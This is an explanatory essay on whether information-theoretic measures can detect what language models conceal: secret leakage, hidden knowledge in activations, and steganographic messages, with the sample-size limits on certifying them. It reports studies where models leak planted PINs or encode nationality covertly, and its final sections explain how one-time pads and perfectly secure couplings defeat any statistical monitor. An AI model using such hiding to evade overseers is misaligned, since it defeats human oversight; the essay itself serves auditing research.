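# Can Information-Theoretic Measures Reliably Detect What an AI Model Conceals?

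## What the measures are and what an audit would claim with them

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, is the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. Its main quantities measure, in units such as bits, how uncertain an observer is about one thing and how much knowing another reduces that uncertainty. Researchers who study large language models have proposed using these quantities to audit models. They hope to show that a model contains information its answers do not express, that its text carries messages an overseer cannot read, or that its outputs reveal data it should protect.

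A bank might run a customer-service assistant on a language model whose prompt contains the customer's account number and an instruction never to disclose it. Even if an auditor reads a thousand replies and never finds the number, the replies might still carry it in some hidden form.

In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small model with publicly available weights. They told the model to keep the PIN secret and asked it for ten random even numbers. For each list, they computed the probability that the model would produce it under each candidate PIN, and chose the candidate with the highest score. With four PINs and a no-PIN condition to choose from, the method was right for 193 of 250 lists, compared with about 50 expected from guessing. Accuracy stayed above 73% after they excluded every list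 containing the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number one digit away from it. With about 20 such lists per PIN, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, out of 10,000 possibilities.

### Entropy, mutual information and their relatives

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable X is before anyone observes it:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log(1/p(x))

The sum runs over the possible values of X, and p(x) is the probability of each. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, and a coin with two heads has zero entropy. A fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, and a four-digit PIN drawn at random has 13.3 bits.

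Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Someone who hears only that a die came up even still has three faces to choose from, so 1.58 bits remain. Mutual information is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

For the die roll and whether it is even or odd, this is 2.58 − 1.58 = 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric and never negative. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, whereas a correlation coefficient can be zero even when they depend on each other strongly. Mutual information also stays the same under any reversible recoding of either variable, such as writing an account number backwards or in a fixed cipher. This appeals to auditors largely because, in principle, they need not guess the code. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese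 and colleagues, 2026) uses this invariance to recoding to build test problems with known answers.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence D(P‖Q) is zero only when P and Q are identical, and the order matters. If P is a coin that always lands heads and Q is a fair coin, D(P‖Q) is 1 bit. The reverse divergence, D(Q‖P), is infinite because a single tail rules out P. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. If two fair coins are glued together so that they always match, HH and TT each have probability 1/2, whereas with independent coins each would have probability 1/4. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 log is 1, so the coins' mutual information is 1 bit.

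Conditional mutual information is what X and Y share once a third variable Z is known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

If X and Z are independent tosses of a fair coin and Y records whether they match, then X is still equally likely to be heads or tails given Y alone, so I(X;Y) = 0. But anyone who has seen Z can work out X from Y, so I(X;Y|Z) = 1 bit. Conditioning can also lower mutual information. If Z is a copy of Y, then I(X;Y|Z) = 0 however strongly X and Y depend on each other. Before measuring anything, an auditor therefore has to decide what the observer already knows.

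Total correlation extends the idea to many variables at once:

TC(X₁,…,Xₙ) = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ)

For two variables, total correlation equals their mutual information. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, gives two examples that apply to the coins. Three copies of one coin toss have a total correlation of 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The two coins and their match record have a total correlation of 3 − 2 = 1 bit, even though every pair is independent.

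All of these quantities describe probability distributions, but a single bank customer's account number is a constant. Its entropy is zero, so its mutual information with any text is also zero, even if the text prints the number in full. The auditor can only measure how the replies change as the number changes, which means running the assistant many times with different numbers. The cleanest way to do this is to plant a secret by drawing the number at random from a known distribution and putting it in the prompt. The auditor then knows the secret's entropy exactly, and nothing else in the conversation can be correlated with the secret by accident.

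### Processing a signal cannot add information

Suppose X influences Z only by way of Y. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

A friend sees whether a die came up even or odd, and misreports it one time in ten. The friend's observation carries 1 bit of information about the die, but the report carries only 0.53 bits. No later processing of the report can recover the lost information unless it draws on another source that depends on the die.

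A summary, translation or table of word counts computed from the bank's replies can contain no more information about the account number than the replies do. It may contain much less, so an auditor who finds nothing in the word counts has not shown that the replies contain nothing about the number.

A decoder, meaning any person, probe or model that tries to recover the secret, is also a form of processing. Whatever information its guesses contain must have been in the text. Fano's inequality turns a decoder's success rate into a number of bits. If the decoder errs with probability e, and the likeliest secret has probability p, then

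I(S;T) ≥ (1 − e) log₂(1/p) − h(e)

Here S is the secret, T is the text, and h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. For the PINs, p is 1/10,000 if the researchers drew them uniformly. If the true success rate is 48%, as in the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the bound is 0.48 × 13.3 − 1.0, or about 5.4 bits. In that case, a batch of about 20 innocuous lists carried at least 5.4 of the PIN's 13.3 bits, and possibly much more, since a better decoder might have recovered the PIN more often.

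### The claims in symbols, and the access each one needs

**Hidden knowledge.** Let A be the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its text. An auditor who alleges hidden knowledge is alleging that A contains something about S that T does not express:

I(S;A|T) > 0

If the secret reaches the text only through the activations, this quantity equals I(S;A) − I(S;T), the information about the secret in the activations minus the information about it in the text. Measuring it requires the model's weights, or at least a record of its activations, and the true value of S for every run. Bhardwaj and colleagues had both, and trained linear probes on the activations at the first generated token. The best probe read the PIN's first digit correctly 97.8% of the time, against 10% for guessing. This result shows that the digit is present in the activations, but a model can satisfy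 the inequality without ever using the secret. A secret in the prompt passes into the first layer almost unchanged, so I(S;A) can equal the full entropy of S even in such a model. Auditors therefore tend to focus on usable information, the part that a specified family of decoders can extract.

They may also ask for more than evidence that the information is present. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about another model's activations, describes concealed knowledge as something a model has learned, uses, and hides when a user asks for it. I(S;A|T) measures neither the use nor the hiding. The study uses twenty fine-tuned copies of one model, each trained to keep a single known word secret, so answers can be checked against that word.

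**A hidden message.** Here the auditor needs a further variable, O, for the overt content of the text, and the claim becomes

I(S;T|O) > 0

Because a reader derives O from T, the quantity equals I(S;T) − I(S;O), which is all the information the text carries about the secret minus what it states openly. The auditor can work from transcripts and known secrets, without the model's internals, but someone has to define what counts as overt, which is difficult. Holtzman (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave five frontier models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked for a story. The word never appeared, yet a second model choosing between two candidate words picked the right one up to 79% of the time, because the secret had shaped the topic, imagery and setting. Those stories contain a hidden message if only literal statements count as overt, but not if imagery does too.

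Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. It involves a sender, a receiver who knows the code, and an auditor who watches the channel. Older detection methods compare a suspect message with a cover distribution, the distribution of ordinary messages with nothing hidden in them. Nobody has such a distribution for a model's written reasoning, because collecting clean samples would require already knowing which ones are clean. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether the message helps the receiver at some task more than it helps a trusted, comparably able agent without the code. This test doesn't need a cover distribution, but the auditor must be able to intercept the message and replay it to both agents, score their responses without real-world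 consequences, and see the effect of any hidden content within the period of the test.

**Leakage.** Write D for the protected data and Y for everything an outsider can observe of the system. The claim is

I(D;Y) > 0

The formula has no term for what a reply says openly, so a reply that prints the account number counts as leaking all of it, even though it hides nothing. Y may also include more than the reply's wording. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) criticizes existing privacy benchmarks for using judges that inspect only the text, since a model can refuse flawlessly in words while other observable properties of its output encode the secret.

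Measuring leakage requires the least access in principle, since the auditor need only vary D and log the outputs, but decoding those outputs may require far more. Bhardwaj and colleagues assumed an adversary with the model's weights, the format of the secret and a close approximation of the prompt template. When they scored Qwen3-8B's lists with a different model, accuracy was much lower. The lists and their mutual information with the PIN were the same, but the observer could extract less of that information.

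### Testing, estimating and certifying

An auditor who reports that mutual information "is positive" may have done any of three quite different things.

Testing checks whether I(S;T) is above zero, which is the same as checking whether S and T are dependent. The 193 correct choices out of 250 establish dependence beyond reasonable doubt, since chance would produce about 50, give or take 6. But a test doesn't measure how strong the dependence is. With enough samples it will detect a dependence of a thousandth of a bit, which may be useless, and with too few it will miss a large one.

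An estimator is a procedure that computes an approximate value of a quantity from a finite sample. Foresti and colleagues compared several families of estimators and found that each could systematically outperform the others on some kind of problem. There is also no guarantee about the direction of an estimate's error. For example, McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, propose estimating H(X) and H(X|Y) separately and subtracting the second from the first. Their procedure tends to overestimate each entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low. They recommend the method as useful but do not offer it as a guarantee.

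Certifying means stating a bound that holds with a stated probability. The PIN experiment supports a lower bound on mutual information. The 95% confidence interval for its 48% success rate runs from 35% to 61%, and putting the bottom of that range into Fano's inequality gives about 3.7 bits. If the PINs were uniform random draws, an auditor could certify "at least 3.7 bits". The best estimate of what this decoder demonstrates is 5.4 bits, and the true mutual information may be higher still. McAllester and Stratos proved that when the auditor assumes nothing about the distributions, the largest lower bound that can be certified grows only with the logarithm of the sample size.

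The bank, however, wants an upper bound, which is harder to certify. One successful decoder is enough to establish a lower bound, but an upper bound has to cover every decoder, including those nobody has tried, so failed attempts cannot establish one. Some upper bounds come from the design of the system. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so an assistant that picks each reply from a menu of 16 fixed sentences gives away at most 4 bits per reply, whatever is in its prompt. Bhardwaj and colleagues saw the same effect when they asked for integers from 1 to 10. The model produced nearly identical lists under every PIN, and detection dropped to 20%, the same as guessing. For free-form text, the upper bound set by entropy is too high to offer much reassurance.

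### Dependence is not intent

Even if the audit shows that the replies depend on the account number, this measurement does not support the conclusion that the model is covertly transmitting the number.

The model may never have used the number. If the number's first digits identify a branch, and the assistant adapts its language to the customer's region, then numbers and replies will be statistically dependent even if the number was never in the prompt. A planted secret rules out this explanation because it is drawn at random, independently of the customer's region. Any remaining dependence is an effect of the secret on the text, which can have ordinary causes. A language model computes the probability of each next word from its entire prompt, so anything in the prompt can shift those probabilities a little.

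Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute their result to this, not to an encoding scheme. Stricter instructions weakened the signal but did not remove it. Accuracy fell from 79% under the standard secrecy instruction to 50% when they told the model to act as if no password existed, and to 44% when they warned it of a leakage audit. That looks more like imperfect concealment than covert signalling. Holtzman calls the leakage in the stories involuntary, and found that giving the model a decoy concept to focus on shifted part of the leak from the secret to the decoy. The leak disappeared in short pieces such as jokes.

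Even a dependence created deliberately through training need not be a secret code. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In their data, the applicant's nationality determined the outcome. The training rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, and penalised any explicit mention of nationality. Decisions based on the resulting summaries were about 90% accurate, whereas the legitimate rule, income above expenses, reached only 70%. The summaries therefore conveyed information about nationality without stating it. But a model without that training could predict the decision from the summaries as accurately as the trained one, at 88% each. The researchers class the encoding as public because anyone can read tone.

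Pérez-Reche points out that all measures of this family are functions of the joint distribution, and that different mechanisms can produce the same distribution. Telling the mechanisms apart requires interventions, finer observation of the process, or further assumptions about its structure. For the bank, that would mean changing the secrecy instruction, adding a decoy number, or checking whether any party can get information from the replies that other readers cannot.

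## How much information a sample can certify

Suppose the bank's assistant holds a 128-bit password instead of an account number, and an auditor suspects that its replies reveal much of the password. The auditor runs the assistant many times with different passwords, records each password with its reply, and computes a lower bound on the mutual information between the two. The number of recorded pairs limits this bound to a low value if the auditor assumes nothing about how passwords and replies are distributed. An auditor who drew the passwords at random from a known distribution can certify far more with a couple of hundred pairs.

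### The ceiling

McAllester and Stratos consider any procedure B that takes N independent samples of a pair (X, Y) and returns a number. It may be a formula, a neural network or anything else, but it has to be trustworthy: whatever the joint distribution of X and Y, the number must be no larger than the true I(X;Y) with probability at least 0.99. They prove that for every distribution and every N of at least 50, with probability at least 0.96,

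B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

The true mutual information doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a procedure with this guarantee will almost always return a number below the same ceiling, whether the replies carry 60 bits about the password or all 128.

| Number of samples | Ceiling on the certificate, in bits |
|---|---|
| 200 | 22.5 |
| 10,000 | 33.8 |
| 1 million | 47.1 |
| 1 billion | 67.0 |
| 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 128 |

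Each doubling of the sample raises the ceiling by 2 bits. To certify all 128 bits of the password, the auditor would need at least 1.5 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take about 48,000 years at a million replies per second. The theorem doesn't prevent the auditor from certifying a short secret such as a four-digit PIN, which has an entropy of 13.3 bits, because the ceiling is already 18.5 bits at 50 samples.

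### Why the sample cannot show more

The proof depends on an imitation of the real system that has little mutual information but produces samples that look the same. For an auditor with 200 samples, one can build a simple version by running the real assistant four million times and recording each password with its reply. The imitation then picks entries at random from this list. It can produce at most four million different passwords, so their entropy, and therefore the mutual information, is at most log₂ 4,000,000, or 21.9 bits.

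If the auditor draws 200 entries from the list, the chance of drawing any entry twice is about 0.5%. Without a repeat, the 200 pairs are 200 independent runs of the real assistant. B has to be valid for every distribution, including the imitation, so it must return 21.9 bits or less on at least 99% of samples from the imitation. Since those samples are almost always like real ones, B must also return 21.9 bits or less on about 99% of samples from the real assistant. For general N, a list of 100N² entries gives a ceiling of 2 ln N + 4.6 nats.

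McAllester and Stratos build their imitation differently. They rank the possible values of X from most to least likely and keep the probabilities of the first kN², where k is a number they can choose freely. They spread the remaining probability evenly over the next kN² values and give the rest none. At most 2kN² values then have nonzero probability, so the imitation's entropy is at most ln(2kN²). Each value in the evenly spread part has a probability of at most 1/(kN²), so a sample of size N will rarely contain any of them twice. As long as it doesn't, the original and the imitation produce the same pattern of counts, meaning how many values appear once, how many twice, and so on.

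B therefore stays at or below ln(2kN²) with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k, where δ is the procedure's allowed error rate. With δ = 0.01 and k = 34, the probability is 0.96 and the ceiling is 2 ln N + 4.2 nats, which is within the theorem's 2 ln N + 5. This proof covers procedures that use only the counts, although McAllester and Stratos state their main theorem for any function of the samples. The list argument extends the proof to those functions, because a draw from the list without repeats matches a real sample in content as well as in counts.

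They also prove a related limit for the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q). Suppose the auditor knows P completely but has only N samples from Q. Any lower bound on the divergence that is valid with probability 1 − δ for every P and Q exceeds ln N with probability at most 4δ. For a million samples, ln N is about 13.8 nats, or 19.9 bits.

The imitation this time is a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. It gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it, so the divergence of P from the mixture is at most ln N. The chance that none of N draws comes from P is at least 1/4, and in that case the auditor sees only draws from Q. This problem arises because divergence depends heavily on outcomes that are common under P and very rare under Q. If an outcome never appears in a million draws from Q, its probability under Q might be one in a million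 or one in 10³⁰, and the auditor cannot tell which from the sample.

Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, restate the ln N limit for an auditor who has samples from both distributions. They conclude that certifying mutual information takes a sample size exponential in its value. That is right, but the exponent depends on the theorem. The ln N limit comes from a theorem about arbitrary pairs of distributions, and under it certifying 128 bits would take about 3 × 10³⁸ samples. In mutual information, the second distribution is always the product of the first one's marginals. The limit proved for that case is 2 ln N + 5, which lowers the figure to about 10¹⁸.

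The same exponential growth affects some widely used neural estimators, which average a ratio of probabilities over independent pairs of X and Y. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, show that even with the ideal ratio, the variance of that average over n samples is at least (eᴵ − 1)/n, where I is the true mutual information in nats. If the true mutual information is 20 bits, eᴵ is about a million, so with 10,000 samples the average, which should be 1, has a standard deviation of at least 10. McAllester and Stratos found a misapplied inequality in the proof of an earlier claim that MINE, one of these estimators, needs only polynomially many samples.

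### What the ceiling leaves open

The theorem limits how large a lower bound on mutual information a sample can certify. It doesn't prevent an auditor from showing that mutual information is above zero, because any positive lower bound is enough to show that.

An auditor can also measure the strength of the dependence with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and lies between 0 and 1. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, extend the ceiling to a family of measures that includes both this distance and mutual information. The ceiling on the total variation distance between the joint distribution and its independent counterpart is within 1/(2kN²) of 1, so it hardly restricts the measure. They estimate the distance by asking a language model whether two texts come from the same source,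 then adding its accuracy on real pairs to its accuracy on shuffled pairs and subtracting one.

This measure is a sensible way to detect dependence, but it can't replace a measurement in bits because it barely distinguishes a large leak from an enormous one. That is also why it is easy to certify. When fully revealed, a one-bit secret scores 0.5, a four-digit PIN scores 0.9999, and a 128-bit password scores 1 when rounded to 38 decimal places.

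Another option is to give up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos estimated the two entropies separately for pairs of related news articles and subtracted, which gave about 120 bits per pair. A certificate based on all 68,348 of their training pairs could not have exceeded 39 bits. But on shuffled pairs the same method gave −2.4 bits, and mutual information cannot be negative.

Finally, the auditor can assume something about the distributions. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) assumes only that each variable has a known, finite set of possible values, and derives intervals with a lower and an upper end that are valid for any sample size. One of its examples has the same structure as the friend who misreports a die's parity one time in ten, where the true mutual information is 0.53 bits. From 100,000 samples, the paper's simplest method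 gives a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.69 bits, and a refined version gives 0.52 to 0.55.

These intervals don't conflict with the ceiling, because they are useful only when the sample is larger than the number of combinations of the two variables' values. No one could collect a sample that large for a secret with 2¹²⁸ possible values.

### Planting the secret

The theorem's difficulty does not arise if the auditor draws the passwords. Since I(S;T) = H(S) − H(S|T), certifying a large value means showing that H(S) is large and that H(S|T) is small. All of the difficulty is in showing that H(S) is large, because both imitations secretly reduce the number of possible values, and no sample of feasible size can rule that out. But an auditor who generated the passwords uniformly at random knows that H(S) is 128 bits without looking at any sample.

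That leaves H(S|T), and a decoder can bound it from above. Suppose the decoder reads a reply t and assigns a probability q(s|t) to every possible secret s. Its loss on a run is log 1/q(s|t) for the true secret, so it is small when the decoder gave the right answer a high probability. The Barber–Agakov bound, which David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003, is

I(S;T) ≥ H(S) − E[log 1/q(S|T)]

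where E denotes the average over runs. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, note that this is usually impossible to evaluate because H(S) is unknown, but that it becomes practical once H(S) is given. They also state how far the bound falls short: by the average divergence between the true probabilities of the secrets given the reply and those the decoder assigned. A perfect decoder would make it exact.

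The average loss is easy to measure. McAllester and Stratos point out that if the loss can't exceed some maximum, the error in its sample average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, however large the entropy. A decoder can guarantee a maximum by assigning every possible secret at least some fixed minimum probability.

Take 200 passwords of 128 bits each, drawn uniformly and independently, with one reply for each. A decoder that the auditor fixed in advance produces one candidate per reply. It gives half its probability to the candidate and spreads the other half evenly over all 2¹²⁸ passwords. When the candidate is right, the loss is 1 bit, and when it is wrong, the loss is 129 bits. Suppose it is right for 100 of the 200 replies. The average loss is then 65 bits. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a margin at 99% confidence of

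128 × √(ln 100 / (2 × 200)) ≈ 13.7 bits

The auditor can therefore certify about 49 bits per reply (128 − 65 − 13.7). The distribution-free ceiling for 200 samples is 22.5 bits.

Fano's inequality gives the same number. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) gives a version for uniform secrets that subtracts a full bit instead of h(e). With 100 successes in 200 attempts, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true success rate at 39.3% or more with 99% confidence, so the bound is 0.393 × 128 − 1, again about 49 bits.

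Fano's inequality in this form reflects only complete recoveries, whereas the Barber–Agakov bound also reflects partial ones. A decoder that always learns the first 64 bits of the password and nothing about the rest will almost never output the whole password, so Fano's inequality yields nothing. But the decoder can assign the true password a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴. If it also keeps half its probability in reserve, its loss is 65 bits every time, and the Barber–Agakov bound certifies 49 bits with the same margin.

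None of this contradicts the theorem, because the planted-secret bound does not hold for every distribution. In the imitation with four million passwords, the true mutual information is at most 21.9 bits, so a certificate of 49 bits would be false. The auditor can ignore the possibility of such an imitation only because the auditor's own random number generator produced the passwords.

A bad generator would bring the problem back. If a program seeds its generator with a 32-bit number, it can produce at most 2³² different passwords, so their entropy is at most 32 bits and the certificate of 49 bits is wrong. Nothing in the data would reveal the mistake, because 200 draws from four billion passwords almost never include a repeat.

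The guarantee also requires the auditor to fix the decoder before using the test data. An auditor who fits a decoder to the same 200 pairs can end up with a lookup table that "recovers" every password, even when the replies contain no information about the passwords. The auditor may try several decoders and report the best one if the margin accounts for this. If the auditor tries 1,000 decoders and the best recovers half the passwords, the adjustment lowers the certificate only from about 49 bits to about 41.

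### Certifying that nothing is there

Now suppose the decoder fails on every reply. The Barber–Agakov bound then certifies no information, but the true mutual information could be anything up to the secret's full 128 bits. For example, if the assistant writes every password backwards and the decoder searches for it forwards, the decoder recovers none of them even though the replies contain all 128 bits. Testing more replies would not help, because it would only show more precisely that this decoder doesn't work.

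Even an auditor who could recognise any leak on sight might miss rare ones. If 200 replies are all clean, the auditor can say with 99% confidence that the assistant leaks in no more than 2.3% of replies. But an assistant that prints the full password in 2.3% of replies leaks an average of 2.9 bits per reply. *Generalized Mutual Information* (2019) gives an example that shows why a sample cannot certify that mutual information is exactly zero. It starts with two independent variables that have four equally likely combinations, then moves some probability onto new combinations. However small that amount is, the variables become dependent, and a finite sample may include none of the new combinations.

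Statisticians know this asymmetry from other problems. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) showed that, without assumptions about a distribution, one can state with 95% confidence that it has at least three peaks, but generally not that it has at most three, because another peak might be too small for the sample to show.

A more modest goal is to rule out mutual information above some threshold ε. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, worked out how many samples it takes to tell zero apart from ε or more. If one variable has a possible values and the other has b, with a at least as large as b, the number is

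min( a^(3/4) b^(1/4) / ε , a^(2/3) b^(1/3) / ε^(4/3) )

up to logarithmic factors. For a yes-or-no secret, a menu of 16 fixed replies and a threshold of 0.01, this is on the order of a thousand. If the replies are instead any 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10⁶⁰ possible replies, and the number is roughly 10⁴³. These are worst-case figures. An auditor with a good decoder can find a strong leak in free text with a few dozen samples, but an auditor who wants to rule leaks out has to deal with the worst case.

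Claims about hidden messages are harder still, because they involve a third variable, the overt content. When all three variables have d possible values each, the number of samples needed by Seyfried and colleagues' method grows as d^(7/4), compared with d for two variables. For d = 100, that is about 30 times as many. They conjecture that no method can do better, and have proved it for some ranges of the parameters.

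An auditor can set an upper bound when the system is simple enough or the auditor knows enough about it. For the yes-or-no secret and the 16 fixed replies, the simplest interval from Stefani and colleagues has a margin of 0.13 bits at a million samples, so if the replies look independent of the secret, the auditor can certify with 95% confidence that they carry at most about 0.13 bits about it. For variables with infinitely many values, Stefani and colleagues suggest grouping the values into a finite number of classes, but this gives only a lower bound, because grouping can lose information.

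For free text, the auditor needs to know the probability of each reply given each secret, which they can compute if they have the model's weights. Poole and colleagues show how to turn these probabilities into an upper bound as well as a lower one. Suppose the auditor draws ten passwords and generates one reply with each. Every reply is 8 times as probable under its own password as under the other nine on average. The upper bound is then log₂ 8 = 3 bits. For the lower bound, the auditor compares each reply's probability with the average over all ten passwords, including its own, and gets 2.2 bits.

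These two numbers bracket the true value only on average over many such batches. To certify the upper number, the auditor also needs a limit on how large the ratio can get, because a reply that prints the password might have a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ and be so rare that it never appears in the sample.

The asymmetry matters even to an auditor trying to prove concealment, because doing so usually means subtracting one quantity from another. For hidden knowledge, a probe can give a lower bound on the information in the activations, but the auditor then has to subtract an upper bound on the information in the text. Subtracting only what a weak text decoder finds would overstate how much the model conceals.

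For a hidden message, the auditor has to subtract an upper bound on the information in the overt content, which can work if the auditor defines overt content narrowly enough. Suppose the auditor defines it as a reply's topic, chosen from a list of 16. The topic can carry at most 4 bits about the password. If a decoder has certified 49 bits in the full replies, at least 45 are in something other than the topic.

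## Hidden messages that leave no statistical trace

A sender who shares a key with the receiver can encode an entire secret in a message that has zero mutual information with the secret. The simplest method is the one-time pad, a cipher that combines the secret with a random key of the same length.

Take a four-bit secret S, 1011, and a key K, 0110, which the sender and receiver produced in advance by tossing a coin. The sender writes 1 wherever the secret and the key differ and 0 wherever they agree. This operation, known as XOR, turns 1011 into the message T, 1101. The receiver applies XOR to the message and the key and gets 1011 back. Anyone without the key learns nothing, because each of the 16 possible secrets leads to 1101 under exactly one of the 16 equally likely keys. If the secret is also a random draw, then

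I(S;T) = 0 bits, but I(S;T|K) = 4 bits

Two coins and a record of whether they match are a one-bit version of the same thing.

Collecting more samples does not help an auditor if the sender uses a fresh key for each message. Suppose the auditor plants 200 million secrets and records each one with its message. These pairs have exactly the distribution they would have if the messages were random bits chosen independently of the secrets. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate will therefore raise an alarm 1% of the time, whatever the sample size. The secret, key and message are jointly dependent, but the auditor could use total correlation to detect this only if they had also recorded the keys.

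Reusing a key removes this protection. If the sender always used 0110, an auditor who knew the secrets could XOR each secret with its message and get 0110 every time. Over n messages, the secrets and messages would share 4(n − 1) bits.

The pad also doesn't hide that there is a message. For example, a bank's assistant that ended its replies with strings like 1101 would soon attract attention.

### How different the messages look

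Gustavus Simmons posed the problem of disguising secret messages in 1983 with a story about two prisoners. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009) retells it. Alice and Bob are planning an escape, but the warden reads everything they write to each other and will put both in solitary confinement at any sign of a code.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a hypothesis test of whether a message comes from the cover distribution P_C, in which nothing is hidden, or from P_S, the distribution of messages with hidden content. Cachin measures security by the divergence D(P_C‖P_S). The smaller the divergence, the harder it is for the warden to tell the two distributions apart.

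The divergence limits every possible detector. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm with probability α and misses hidden content with probability β. Its verdict is a form of processing, and processing can't increase the divergence between two distributions. For independent messages the divergences add up, so a detector that sees n of them must satisfy

α ln(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β) ≤ n D(P_C‖P_S)

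Suppose the divergence is 0.0001 nats per message, and the auditor will accept 1% false alarms and 50% misses. The left side is then 0.64, so the auditor needs at least about 6,400 messages. Cutting the misses to 1% raises the minimum to about 45,000. A detector that examines a single message, with a 1% false alarm rate, can catch at most 1.15% of altered messages.

Sometimes a simple detector comes close to this limit. Suppose the altered messages look like ordinary ones, except that one in 10,000 contains a phrase that ordinary messages never contain. The divergence is again 0.0001 nats. A detector that looks for the phrase never raises a false alarm, and has an even chance of seeing it within about 6,900 messages. But the auditor has to know the phrase in advance. In general, the best detector depends on the distributions of both ordinary and altered messages, and an auditor who doesn't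 know them may need far more data than the bound implies. Anwar and colleagues propose a test that avoids the need to know the cover distribution by looking for a receiver who benefits from the message.

The total divergence matters more than the divergence per message. Cachin also proposed a looser standard for long sequences, under which the divergence per symbol only has to shrink towards zero. Wang and Moulin (2008) object in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that the total can still grow without limit, and then the warden eventually makes almost no errors. For example, a million messages at 0.00001 nats each add up to 10 nats, enough for the best detector to be right nearly every time.

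### Perfect security

If P_S and P_C are identical, the divergence is zero, and so is the right side of the bound for any number of messages. The detector then flags altered messages exactly as often as ordinary ones. Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure.

Perfectly secure systems exist, and a theorem describes all of them in terms of couplings. A coupling is a joint distribution of two variables that keeps each variable's own distribution unchanged. Two fair coins tossed separately form one coupling, and two fair coins glued together form another, because each coin is still fair on its own.

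In steganography, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved in 2023 that a way of encoding encrypted secrets as messages is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, which is a joint distribution of two variables that preserves the distribution of each. Here one variable is the encrypted secret, which the key has turned into uniformly random bits, and the other is an ordinary message. Because the coupling preserves the distribution of ordinary messages, someone who sees only the messages finds no statistical sign of the secrets. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota, Sam and colleagues, 2024) restates the result.

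The entropies of the encrypted secret and the message are each fixed, so the coupling with the lowest joint entropy has the most mutual information and conveys the most. Finding that coupling exactly is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known, but Sokota and colleagues cite a fast approximation that comes within about 0.53 bits of the minimum. Very large sets of possible messages are harder to handle. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes one earlier coupling method as too slow to be practical with a language model's full vocabulary, and reports that the method's receiver sometimes decodes bits wrongly.

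The entropy of a reply limits how much information it can hide. With perfectly secure replies, the sender can't raise that limit by making the replies more varied. If the bank's assistant always gives the same reply to a given question, it can't hide anything in that reply.

A hiding scheme can be perfectly secure in Cachin's sense even though its output has nonzero mutual information with the secret. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2008) shows that a sender can achieve perfect security without a key, as long as the hidden text already looks like random bits. Anyone who knows the method can extract those bits, but an ordinary observer can't tell whether they are a message or noise. An auditor who planted the secret can identify the message by matching the extracted bits to it.

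| What the sender does with a random secret | Divergence from ordinary messages | Mutual information with the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Applies a one-time pad and prints the result | Large | Zero |
| Hides the secret perfectly, without a key | Zero | Up to the whole secret |
| Applies a one-time pad and hides the result perfectly | Zero | Zero |

A sender who combines the pad with perfect hiding therefore defeats both a comparison with ordinary messages and a comparison with planted secrets.

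### Security against any feasible test

The one-time pad uses up as many bits of key as it hides. A sender with a short key has to use it repeatedly, and mutual information must then appear. If the sender hides n independent secrets under one key, and the receiver can recover them all, then all the secrets and all the messages together share at least

n H(S) − H(K)

The mutual information between the messages and the secrets is at least the entropy of the secrets minus H(K), the entropy of the key. This is because the messages and the key together determine every secret, and the key supplies at most H(K) bits of that information. For example, suppose an assistant uses a single 256-bit key to hide a new random four-digit PIN in each of 1,000 replies. The PINs have 13,288 bits of entropy in total, so the mutual information is at least 13,000 bits.

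An auditor may still have no practical way to find any of the hidden information. With a good cipher, detecting the dependence could take about as much work as trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys. Estimates of mutual information from practical decoders would stay near zero.

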